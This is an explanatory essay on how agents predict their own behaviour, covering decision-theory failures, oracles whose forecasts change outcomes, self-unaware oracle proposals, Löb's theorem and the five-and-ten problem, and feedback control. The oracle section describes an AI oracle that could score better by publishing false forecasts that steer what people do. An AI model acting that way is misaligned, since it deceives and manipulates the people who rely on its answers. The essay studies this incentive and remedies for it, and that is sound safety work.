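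Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. If a learner's value estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the actions it values most, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent draws its moves from the agent's own policy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only ratifiable policy is to defect, which earns the learner 1 point per game, although always cooperating would earn 3.

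Some learners never settle on a policy in a problem called Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action it values most cannot do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Learners that choose more randomly when the actions' estimated values are close did better in the experiments. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo was only half as bad as being caught in Damascus, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

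These failures depend on what the learner assigns values to, so they don't show that an agent needs a self-model when others predict it. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and converge to the policy with the highest evidential value. Such a learner could always take one box for a while, then always take both, and compare its earnings without having to represent the predictor or itself.

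The outcome also depends on what the predictor tracks. If it predicts the agent's actual choice with fixed accuracy, the reward depends only on the action, and an ordinary learner will find that taking one box earns more. Likewise, if a twin matches the agent's actual move with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5 − 4q. A learner that has no decision theory and only averages its rewards will therefore learn to cooperate when q is above 5/7.

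### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can face a similar problem if people act on its answers. Rubi and Johannes discuss oracles in a different sense, meaning AI systems that only answer questions. If a trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. A predicted fall also comes true, because people sell. Each of these forecasts is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once everyone has seen it.

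Suppose an oracle has to forecast the chance of a bank run, which is 20% if no forecast is published. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance, because nervous customers withdraw their money. An oracle that ignores its influence publishes 20%, which raises the chance to 30%, so its forecast is 10 points too low. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 40%.

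A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Error in the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | none | 0.24 |

The fixed point gives the correct probability but the worst score of the three, because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. An oracle that chose its answers to maximise its score would publish 0%, which is false but keeps the customers calm. Rubi and Johannes worry about this incentive, since an oracle rewarded for accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable. The effect happens to be good for the bank, but it might not be good in other cases.

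The loss from ignoring influence can be much larger. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% with no forecast, 5% after any forecast of up to 10%, and 95% after any higher one. An oracle that ignores its influence publishes 15%, which raises the chance to 95%, so the forecast is wrong by 80 points. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be correct and would get the same score, so scoring for accuracy alone does not favour the one that saves the bank. If nobody acts on the forecast, ignoring its influence does not reduce accuracy.

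To account for its influence, the oracle has to predict how customers would respond to each possible forecast. This is action-conditioned prediction, with the published forecast as the action, and it doesn't require self-simulation.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed building an oracle that can't reason in this way. Its world model would contain no marker for itself, its parts or the effects of its answers. A fixed algorithm would search a huge space of models for the one that best predicts data such as text and video from the internet. People would ask it for, say, the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The oracle might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs a famous oracle, but it could not conclude that it was that oracle. Byrnes argued that such a system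 would not manipulate people, because it could not use the effects of its answers in its plans.

In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for accuracy may produce a self-model. Byrnes conceded that one of the original examples was doubtful for this reason. Even a simple search algorithm may select a predictive model that has a concept of itself. Nobody knows how to tell in advance whether training will produce a self-model.

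An oracle without that concept could still learn to account for its influence by reading public records of its forecasts. In the example where each point of the forecast adds half a point, suppose it publishes 20% the first time. Before the next forecast, it reads that a famous oracle published 20%, assumes that customers will see the same figure again, and publishes 30%. It then publishes 35%, then 37.5%, approaching the fixed point of 40%. It becomes accurate by predicting its own output as it would predict any other institution's. But it never considers publishing 0% to calm the customers, because its model does not represent its answer as something it can choose.

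Another commenter made a similar distinction, defining an agent as a system whose model has a free variable for its action and which chooses that action by its predicted consequences. On this view, such a system is an agent even if it has no record of which computer it runs on, and storing that fact would not turn a pure predictor into an agent.

Rubi and Johannes agree that an oracle unaware of its own existence would be safer, but they expect it to be hard to build. Removing particular facts from a trained model is unreliable and may make its predictions worse. Removing them from the training data may not help either, because an oracle might work out that it exists just from the fact that machines can make predictions. A sophisticated oracle might also model a copy of itself that models another copy, and so on, and end up at a fixed point that nobody chose.

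They consider it easier to train an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The operators hide a small, random share of its answers until the outcome is known, and train it only on those cases. In the first bank example, the oracle would learn to predict 20%. That forecast is wrong once published, but the training gives the oracle no incentive to influence the customers. This method can fail when there are several oracles. If two companies ask their oracles about the price of computer chips, each oracle predicts the price as if its own answer were hidden and the other's were public. Each then adjusts its forecast to the other's, and the two can settle on a fixed point that neither would have reached alone.

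## Why a planner cannot simulate itself in full

The strictest way for a planner to predict its later actions would be to run an exact copy of itself inside its own model. That copy would have to run another exact copy, and so on without end, which no finite machine can do. A planner can still contain its own source code, predict itself roughly, or rely on a later self whose choices it can't predict.

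### The size limit

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that models the world in every detail must also model itself in every detail, so its self-model must be as big as the whole agent. Suppose a planner has a billion bits of memory. A model that distinguishes every state this memory could be in also needs a billion bits, which leaves no memory for modelling the rest of the world or running the search.

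A planner that kept half its memory blank could store a snapshot of the other half there. But as soon as it used the snapshot to compute anything, its memory would change and the snapshot would be out of date. To predict itself completely, a planner would have to predict itself making that prediction, and so on. *Undecidability everywhere?* connects this regress with a paradox that Karl Popper named after Tristram Shandy, the fictional narrator who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

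The size limit applies only to exact models. A planner can describe itself roughly in a few thousand bits, just as it can describe an office without listing the air molecules.

### The time limit

Exact self-simulation also takes too long. Suppose the office heating program looks six hours ahead and predicts its later choices by running its own planning routine. For each of the two settings it could choose now, it predicts the temperature an hour later, runs a simulated planner to find the next setting, and repeats this until the six hours end. Each simulated planner does the same for the hours that remain. This takes 3⁶ − 1 = 728 hourly predictions, while searching the whole tree of schedules takes only 126. Storing and reusing the answers would eliminate the extra predictions, but the program would then in effect be doing a tree search. If each simulated planner looks a full six hours ahead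 from its own position, as the real program does, the calculation never ends.

In the discussion of *World-models containing self-models*, Jessica Taylor gave a more general argument about agents that learn their models. Suppose an agent runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps each. There are about 2^l hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l × t steps, but each hypothesis gets at most t. A hypothesis that simulated the agent step by step would run out of time long before it finished. Even at l = 20, less than three letters of text, the agent does about a million times as much work as any hypothesis it considers. Raising t doesn't change that ratio, and each extra bit of l doubles it.

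Dewey replied that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as smart as itself, so approximation might be enough. Taylor answered that a hypothesis with t steps would still have to predict a computation of 2^l × t steps, and that reflective oracles have no obvious counterpart for machines with limited time. They agreed that the underlying problem is how a small computation can reason about a large one. The 2^l factor applies to agents that test hypotheses by brute force. A system that trains a single model avoids it, but simulating itself step by step would still take at least as long as acting.

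Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sketches a proof that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. Imagine a table with a row for every program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and a column for every question. Suppose a general method could fill in any cell within the same limit. A contrarian program could then use that method to work out how program k would answer question k, and give the opposite answer. The contrarian program would also meet the time limit, so it would have its own row. But when it received the question with its own number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so no such method can exist. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* uses a similar argument to prove that no physical computer is predictable to itself.

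Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is a worst-case result, however, and Lloyd gives an everyday counterexample. For years, Lloyd studied the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length and then always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, an order Lloyd's wife knew in advance.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) goes too far in applying such a limit to individual machines. Sung argues that a machine with T steps can't decide whether it will itself halt by step T, because simulating T steps takes at least T steps and outputting the answer takes one more. That may hold for step-by-step simulation, but a program that prints "I will stop within a hundred steps" and then does so has correctly predicted its own halting. So a planner may be able to predict some of its decisions with little computation. If it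 could predict all of them accurately with little computation, though, it might as well act on the predictions and stop planning.

### Programs that contain their own source code

Neither limit prevents a program from referring to itself. Programmers demonstrate this with quines, which are programs that print their own text. The trick also works in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

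An instruction can make anyone who follows it write out the whole instruction again. It does this by containing half of its own text and a method for producing the rest, rather than a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its complete source code and then analyse it or run it. According to *Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds*, the computation needed to read the code does not depend on the length of the program's input. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself, but adds that deterministic behaviour may still be unpredictable. A planner with a billion bits of memory can store a million bits of source code.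 That code determines what the planner will do in every situation, but the planner may have to run it to find out.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that people could be living in a simulation on a computer they are running themselves. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't contradict the size limit or show that a finite planner could simulate itself in full, let alone quickly enough to use the result.

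### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code can try to prove things about its own behaviour, which may be much quicker than simulating it. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can go wrong even when the agent only has to choose between $5 and $10. Their agent knows its own code and the code of its world, where it receives whichever amount it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

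One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, where □P means that P is provable,

□(□P → P) → □P.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) emphasises that the condition concerns what the system can prove about itself, and that outside observers' confidence in it isn't enough. For the agent, let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

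1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can establish this from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

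Every step is logically correct, so thinking for longer won't help the agent. It needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, and it can't learn that from the "if" of formal logic. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof.

It is unclear how long a search has to be before this happens. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine says it is an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of "if P has a proof, then P is true".

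The example also depends on the agent taking the $10 by default. If it tried short proofs first and accepted the first one it found about both bills, it would take the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But in a more complicated world, proofs about real consequences get longer while spurious proofs stay about the same length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

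### What the repairs cost

Tree search avoids the problem because it tries each action in its model without predicting which one it will take. An agent that keeps its self-knowledge needs a different solution.

A little uncertainty about its own hardware is not enough for a planner to evaluate its options correctly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go wrong too. Its probability of going right is above zero, so it can calculate the expected result of going right. But that calculation assumes it is insane, and if it always goes left for that reason, its reasoning has failed.

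The agent could instead explore, by sometimes taking an action at random to see what happens. This works only if it can't predict when it will explore, since it could otherwise dismiss the results as a special case. In the choice between bills, an agent that explores by taking the $5 in 1% of its choices loses an average of only 5 cents per choice. Exploring can do much more harm elsewhere. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. An agent with a 0.1% chance of shutting itself off at each step has only a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 steps.

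An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and would reject an applicant who had already decided to steal, but a random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regarded it as a one-off. An agent that learned about theft only from random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

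Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action does something else. If the agent's formal system proves only true statements, it can then never find a proof of what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains why some defiance is necessary. An agent that always complies with a proof about its own action can end up taking any action, because "if there is a proof that I will do this, I will do it" is the condition for Löb's theorem.

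Garrabrant notes that the chicken rule was designed for systems that draw every consequence of what they prove. A practical theorem prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take the $5", so the rule would not be triggered. Ignoring proofs about its own action is not enough to protect the agent either. In Garrabrant's example, an agent and its twin each choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can ignore the proof that it will take the $5 and still prove that its twin will, which makes taking the $10 look worthless.

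### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Philosophers have a similar dispute over whether "deliberation crowds out prediction" in people. Levi distinguishes two forms of this thesis. In the weak form, a person making a choice must regard every option as a serious possibility. In the strong form, which Levi and Spohn both support, the person should not assign probabilities to the individual options.

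In Levi's argument, you prefer tea to coffee and somebody offers you a bet that pays $10 if you choose tea. You can accept the bet and choose tea, so it is worth any price up to $10. If the price you would pay reveals how probable you think it is that you will choose tea, you must be certain that you will. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility, so you have only one option and nothing to deliberate about.

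Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that someone who doubted they would choose tea after taking the bet might refuse to pay so much. Levi replies that accepting the bet and choosing tea is a single option within your control, so there is no room for doubt. This answer is sound for Levi's case, but it relies on perfect control over what follows. Professor Procrastinate lacks that control, so he would be unwise to bet on writing the review.

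Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that people do have probabilities for their own actions while deliberating. While choosing a drink, you can judge that you are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to order both than to order a shot of petrol. If you couldn't have these probabilities, you couldn't have probabilities for some other events either. For example, if you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq, you couldn't have a probability for her worrying. Finally, your probabilities would have to vanish when you started deliberating and return when you stopped, although you had learned nothing to justify either change.

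Levi can accept much of this, because he claims only that such probabilities play no role in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* concludes that disagreements over the thesis, including Joyce's with its supporters, are often about terminology. The thesis holds if probabilities are defined by bets, but fails if that definition is trivially extended.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, separates the question of whether you will do something, which evidence bears on, from the question of whether to do it, which the advantages and drawbacks of acting bear on. In one example, you pay neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go, and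 you decide to go. You could still make this decision after confidently predicting it, and you still had to make it yourself.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent confuses these questions. The statement "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent will take the $5, but the agent treats it as a reason to take the $5.

These arguments mostly concern options someone is choosing between now. Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own actions when they are not deliberating about them or lack control over them. The wedding guest is in that position when predicting their behaviour at the party. According to Hieronymi, people normally treat their later decisions as theirs to settle now, and predict and plan around them only when they can't count on themselves. Hieronymi considers this a defect of agency, an ordinary kind of weakness of will, but not necessarily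 a mistake in reasoning.

Present and later choices can still be hard to separate. Hájek imagines deciding between pizza and Chinese food, knowing that next Tuesday's choice will be the same as tonight's. A probability for pizza next Tuesday is therefore also a probability for pizza tonight. A planner can compare its present options without estimating how likely it is to choose each one if it uses only conditional predictions, such as "if I choose pizza tonight, I will choose it next Tuesday".

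### Trusting a later self without predicting it

A planner often needs to know only that its later self will choose well, not what it will choose. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win but can't predict the moves. A beginner who could predict every move could play just as well. Demski and Garrabrant call this trust in a future self Vingean reflection.

Hibbard's self-modelling agent bases its trust in its later self on a track record. But this kind of trust is hard to fit into standard Bayesian theory, which assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. If such an agent knew its own code and knew that its later self would act rationally, it would already know what that self would do.

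Agents that require proof face a worse problem. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and wants to leave later decisions to a self that reasons in the same formal system. It can't check proofs that its later self hasn't found yet, so it has to prove in advance that whatever the later self proves will be true. That means proving "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every P that might matter. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every such P, including "this action is safe" for a fatal action. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement.

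An agent can safely trust a weaker formal system than its own, but the system gets weaker with each successive handover. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but somewhat unnatural. It suggests, among other things, letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

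The obstacle also affects theories of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to AI systems that improve themselves. Such a system can't fully certify a modified successor, although replacing proof with probability avoids part of the problem. The paper concludes that such limits constrain self-improvement but don't rule it out.

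An agent that simply assumes its later self will do a job can put the job off for ever, as the heating controller did with descaling the boiler. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. The agent needs some evidence that its later self will act, though not necessarily a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a reasoner that adjusts its estimates as it encounters new arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such a reasoner from trusting itself, but nobody yet understands clearly how it would work.

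### Expanding a self-model only where needed

A planner can include a reference to itself in its model and evaluate that reference only when a question depends on it, which programmers call lazy evaluation. The heating program's model could contain the entry "at each later hour, the planner chooses the setting", with a pointer to the planner's code. This entry refers to the complete planner but takes up almost no space.

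The program can use its track record to predict whether the office will be warm at nine tomorrow, without simulating itself. To predict how much electricity it will use at five, it may have to run the planner once on tomorrow's weather forecast. That run can use an ordinary tree search that doesn't simulate the planner again, so the self-simulation is only one level deep and covers only one decision.

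Using a log of past behaviour would take even less computation. But if the program detected that a fault had halved its processor's speed, the log would contain only behaviour from before the fault, while a model with access to the code could predict that the planner would now examine fewer schedules.

A planner has more difficulty knowing where to stop expanding its model when there are copies of it. If two programs each decide what to do by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. Levine describes a solution in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average.

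Programs can also use proofs to predict each other without simulating each other. A program called FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would then cooperate itself, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and both cooperate. The same theorem makes the five-and-ten agent take the smaller bill.

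When a planner lacks the computing resources for a simulation or a proof, it needs a probability for the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. Logical induction, which Levine also describes, treats mathematical statements like shares on a stock market and prices them while a slow process proves more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. A planner could use such a price as its probability that it will turn the heating on at five, before working out whether it will. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so the planner can't use it to judge how far to trust the price on a particular morning.

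## Feedback controllers that reach goals without planning

A feedback controller responds only to the measured gap between the current state and its target, so it can reach the target without predicting the world or its own behaviour. A planner, by contrast, compares possible futures and therefore needs some way to represent its later actions.

### Thermostats and cruise control

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor falls to 20 °C and off when the sensor reaches 21 °C. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster, so the heating comes on sooner and stays on longer. If twenty guests arrive, the heating stays off longer. The thermostat can't detect or represent windows or guests, but it can still compensate for them because anything that warms or cools the room changes the temperature, which is the only quantity it measures.

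A feedback controller keeps its own measurement on target, so a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only if its sensor measures the room correctly. Richard Kennaway, who has programmed simulated walking robots and written about control theory for non-engineers, gives the example of a candle placed beside the thermostat, which keeps the sensor five degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The sensor still stays between 20 and 21 °C, but the room now stays between 15 and 16 °C.

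A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. A simple cruise control adjusts the engine in proportion to the gap:

output = c × (target speed − measured speed).

Suppose the target is 100 km/h, and for every 1 km/h of shortfall the controller makes the car gain an extra 0.5 km/h per second. The car then starts up a hill that takes away 2 km/h per second. It slows until the shortfall reaches 4 km/h, where the extra power offsets the hill, and then climbs at a steady 96 km/h. A headwind that slowed the car equally would produce the same response. Doubling the extra power applied per 1 km/h of shortfall would halve the remaining gap to 2 km/h.

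### Integral and derivative terms

Proportional control can't close the gap completely, because on the hill it provides extra power only while the car is too slow. Engineers therefore often use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two more terms:

output = K₁ × gap + K₂ × (sum of past gaps) + K₃ × (rate of change of the gap).

The integral term depends on the sum of past gaps. While the car is too slow, the sum and the power both keep growing, so the car can only settle at exactly 100 km/h. Suppose the controller updates once a second, and each unit of the sum makes the car gain another 0.1 km/h per second. On the same hill, the car slows to about 97 km/h, then returns to within 1 km/h of the target nine seconds after the hill begins. The sum approaches 20, which provides the 2 km/h per second needed to cancel the hill.

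This sum ends up matching the hill's effect, so one could argue that it represents the hill, but a headwind or a dragging brake could produce the same sum. It also contains no information about the road ahead. When the car reaches the top, the sum is still about 20, so the car speeds up past 100 km/h until the excess speed brings the sum back down.

The derivative term reduces this kind of overshoot. If the car is 3 km/h too slow but gaining speed quickly, the term cuts the power before the car reaches its target. This amounts to a very simple prediction that the car's speed will keep following its present trend for a moment, but the controller doesn't work out what its own next output will be.

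### Bacteria and trees

*Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* treats engineers' models of devices like these as a starting point for modelling how organisms keep themselves stable. Feedback also lets organisms find things. The bacterium *E. coli*, which can't steer towards food, swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. It compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive one is rising.

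Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last two seconds towards food and one second away from it. One run in each direction then brings it 20 micrometres closer in three seconds. *Direct Orientation and Feedback* explains that animals use successive comparisons when a gradient is too shallow to compare two places at once. *E. coli* is only about two micrometres long, so it has the same problem. To make successive comparisons, it needs a few seconds of chemical memory, but it doesn't need a map or a representation of its next turn.

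Trees can achieve a great deal without any known internal search. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a single tree in a sealed region 100 metres across. Very few of the possible arrangements of the region's atoms contain a full-grown tree, yet the system tends towards one of these even if somebody moves the soil, cuts off branches or fells the tree at its base. *Feedback is central to agency* adds that a tree grows less where something blocks the light, and that its roots adapt when its water source moves. Flint thinks no machine yet matches this robustness.

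But a tree pursues only a narrow range of outcomes. Changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once, so it is much harder to retarget than Flint's robot. Trees are therefore good evidence that a system that doesn't plan can reach an improbable state despite many disturbances, but weak evidence that such a system can serve many different goals.

*The Road to Wanting*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes even amoebas and thermostats as showing "wantlike" behaviour, which it calls integral to steering the world successfully. In this sense, a system can want something without planning how to get it.

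### Kennaway's case against hidden models

Kennaway denies that a controller must contain a model of what it controls, or must measure or predict disturbances, but accepts that engineers can build controllers that do these things. Kennaway thinks people are strongly tempted to assume that control requires them.

Kennaway defines a model as something whose parts relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the world do, so that it can be used to predict how the world will behave. A model-based controller has a component that takes the same inputs as the real process and calculates nearly the same outputs. A thermostat has only a measurement, a target and a switching rule. The rule doesn't describe how rooms warm up, so the same thermostat can work well in many different rooms.

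Kennaway's own example is a simulated six-legged robot that uses 44 proportional controllers to walk over hills to food. The robot has no information about the terrain ahead, though people who see it go round a hill tend to think it planned the route. It has a limited model of itself, because it calculates the positions of its feet from its joint angles and limb lengths. This lets it track its current posture, but it does not predict its next step.

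One critic replied that a controller has a model whenever there is mutual information between the controller and its environment. On this definition, a thermostat has a model if knowing its sensor reading lets you describe the room in fewer words. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives a formal definition of this kind. If K(W) is the length of the shortest program that describes a world W, a regulator R contains an internal model of W when

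K(W | R) < K(W),

apart from small correction terms. In other words, W takes a shorter program to describe once R is available. The definition applies to individual objects, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over possible worlds.

Kennaway answered that a thermometer has the same information about temperature as a thermostat but controls nothing, so the switching rule explains how the thermostat works, and the information can't. Kennaway also checked how writers on two related blogs used the word "model" and found that they nearly always meant something similar in structure to the thing modelled. On this view, calling any correlation a model changes the word's meaning to save the claim that every controller has one.

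A second critic objected that the word "model" was too vague, since even a rock could count as a model of the universe under a suitable interpretation. Another commenter replied that a competent engineer can open a device and find out whether it is running a model of its surroundings. This test works well for a thermostat but would be harder to apply to a brain or a large neural network.

Other critics argued that a thermostat's success depends on its designer's model. Someone had to reason that heating should come on when a room is cold, and the thermostat succeeds by following that conclusion, much as a person can sensibly repeat a decision without working it out again. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model but replied that the finished device works only through what the designer put into it. You can explain how the device works by examining it, without knowing how it was invented,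 and inventors are sometimes wrong about how their own inventions work.

By the end, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Good controllers fit their surroundings because people or evolution made them fit, and a thermostat doesn't repeat that process every time it switches. Kennaway's answer addresses what a system must contain while it is working, but an account of where all the optimisation came from must also include the designer. Even if mutual information counts as a model, the thermostat's information is about the present temperature, so it still has no model of its own later switching.

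### When a model improves control

In a later exchange, Kennaway criticised the neuroscientist Michael Graziano for treating it as a fundamental principle of control engineering that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls. He argued that Graziano's sources, including the paper behind the good regulator theorem, don't support this. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the self-unaware oracle, agreed that a model isn't essential but argued that it often helps.

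Byrnes imagined a thermostat with a camera and a supercomputer. It could learn that cocktail glasses mean a party is about to start, and that the guests will overheat the room. If the room has a heater but no air conditioning, the thermostat can't help once the room is too hot, but it can let the room cool beforehand. Suppose the room would otherwise be at exactly the right temperature before the party and 10 degrees too warm during it. Letting it cool by 2 degrees in advance leaves it 8 degrees too warm during the party, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 0² + 10² = 100 to 2² + 8² = 68.

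Kennaway thought a thermostat that plans by model predictive control was absurd, since a metal strip and a pair of contacts are enough. But Byrnes wasn't recommending it as a product, and the calculation is correct. Ordinary feedback can't respond to guests who haven't arrived yet. The planning thermostat has to predict the guests and the effects of its heater settings, but it can treat its later settings as options to choose from instead of predicting them.

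Byrnes also argued that models are easier to learn than rules for acting. A wrong prediction shows in detail what the system should have predicted, while a bad action doesn't show which action would have been better. A system can also improve its model using observations of behaviour it would not choose. For these reasons, Byrnes thinks that brains use models and model predictive control to regulate and move the body, and that designs without models would work less well. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but Byrnes offered no experiments on brains in this exchange. Kennaway had earlier said that how far brains rely on models is an empirical question.

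Kennaway's best objection was that controlling a system well makes it harder to learn a model of it at the same time. Good control keeps the system within a narrow range, so the data contain little information about how it behaves elsewhere. The learned model can drift without any visible error until control suddenly fails. The failure produces more varied data, the model improves, and control returns until the model drifts again. Engineers have observed these bursts of instability in adaptive controllers. Byrnes replied that the controller should sometimes try other actions to check its model. This would provide the missing data, but control would be worse during the tests.

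### How much feedback can achieve per bit of information

Even without a model, feedback control needs information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can achieve with a given amount. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 4 bits for 16 equally likely states. The mutual information I(X; C) is the amount by which knowing the controller's state C reduces uncertainty about X. An open-loop controller, such as the heating timetable, acts without measuring X, while a closed-loop controller measures X first. If ΔH is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves, then

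ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same available actions. So each bit of information can reduce entropy by at most one extra bit.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without measuring the state, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it just as unknown. If it measures first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy. If one action set the system to 0 whatever its state, the controller would not need to measure it.

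The proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers, one for each sensor reading:

1. After reading c, the controller takes an action suited to the states that are still possible. The action can remove at most ΔH_open from the remaining entropy, so on average H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open, where X′ is the state afterwards.
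2. Someone who hasn't seen the reading is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C).
3. The total reduction, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open. The first two terms of this limit are the mutual information.

In step 1, each reading produces a different distribution over possible states, and an action might work better on some of these than on the original distribution. ΔH_open therefore has to be the largest reduction that any single action could achieve from any starting distribution.

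A proportional controller can reach the limit exactly. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and a sensor shows which one-degree band it is in, giving 4 bits of information. If the controller can shift the temperature by any amount in one step, it subtracts the measured gap and leaves the temperature within a single one-degree band, which removes 4 bits of entropy. A fixed shift would move the range without narrowing it, so ΔH_open is zero. Planning could not reduce the entropy further with the same sensor reading and actions.

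A simple feedback controller can waste information when its sensor is noisy. If the sensor's random errors are as large as the variation in temperature, and both follow bell curves, a reading contains half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects the whole measured gap doesn't reduce the variation, because it replaces the original variation with an equal amount of sensor error. Correcting half the gap uses all the information in the reading and reduces the temperature's entropy by half a bit. A designer who knows the size of the noise can build this fraction into the controller as a constant.

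Feedback can even stabilise chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow so quickly that long-range prediction is hopeless. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a number that changes at each step by the rule

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ).

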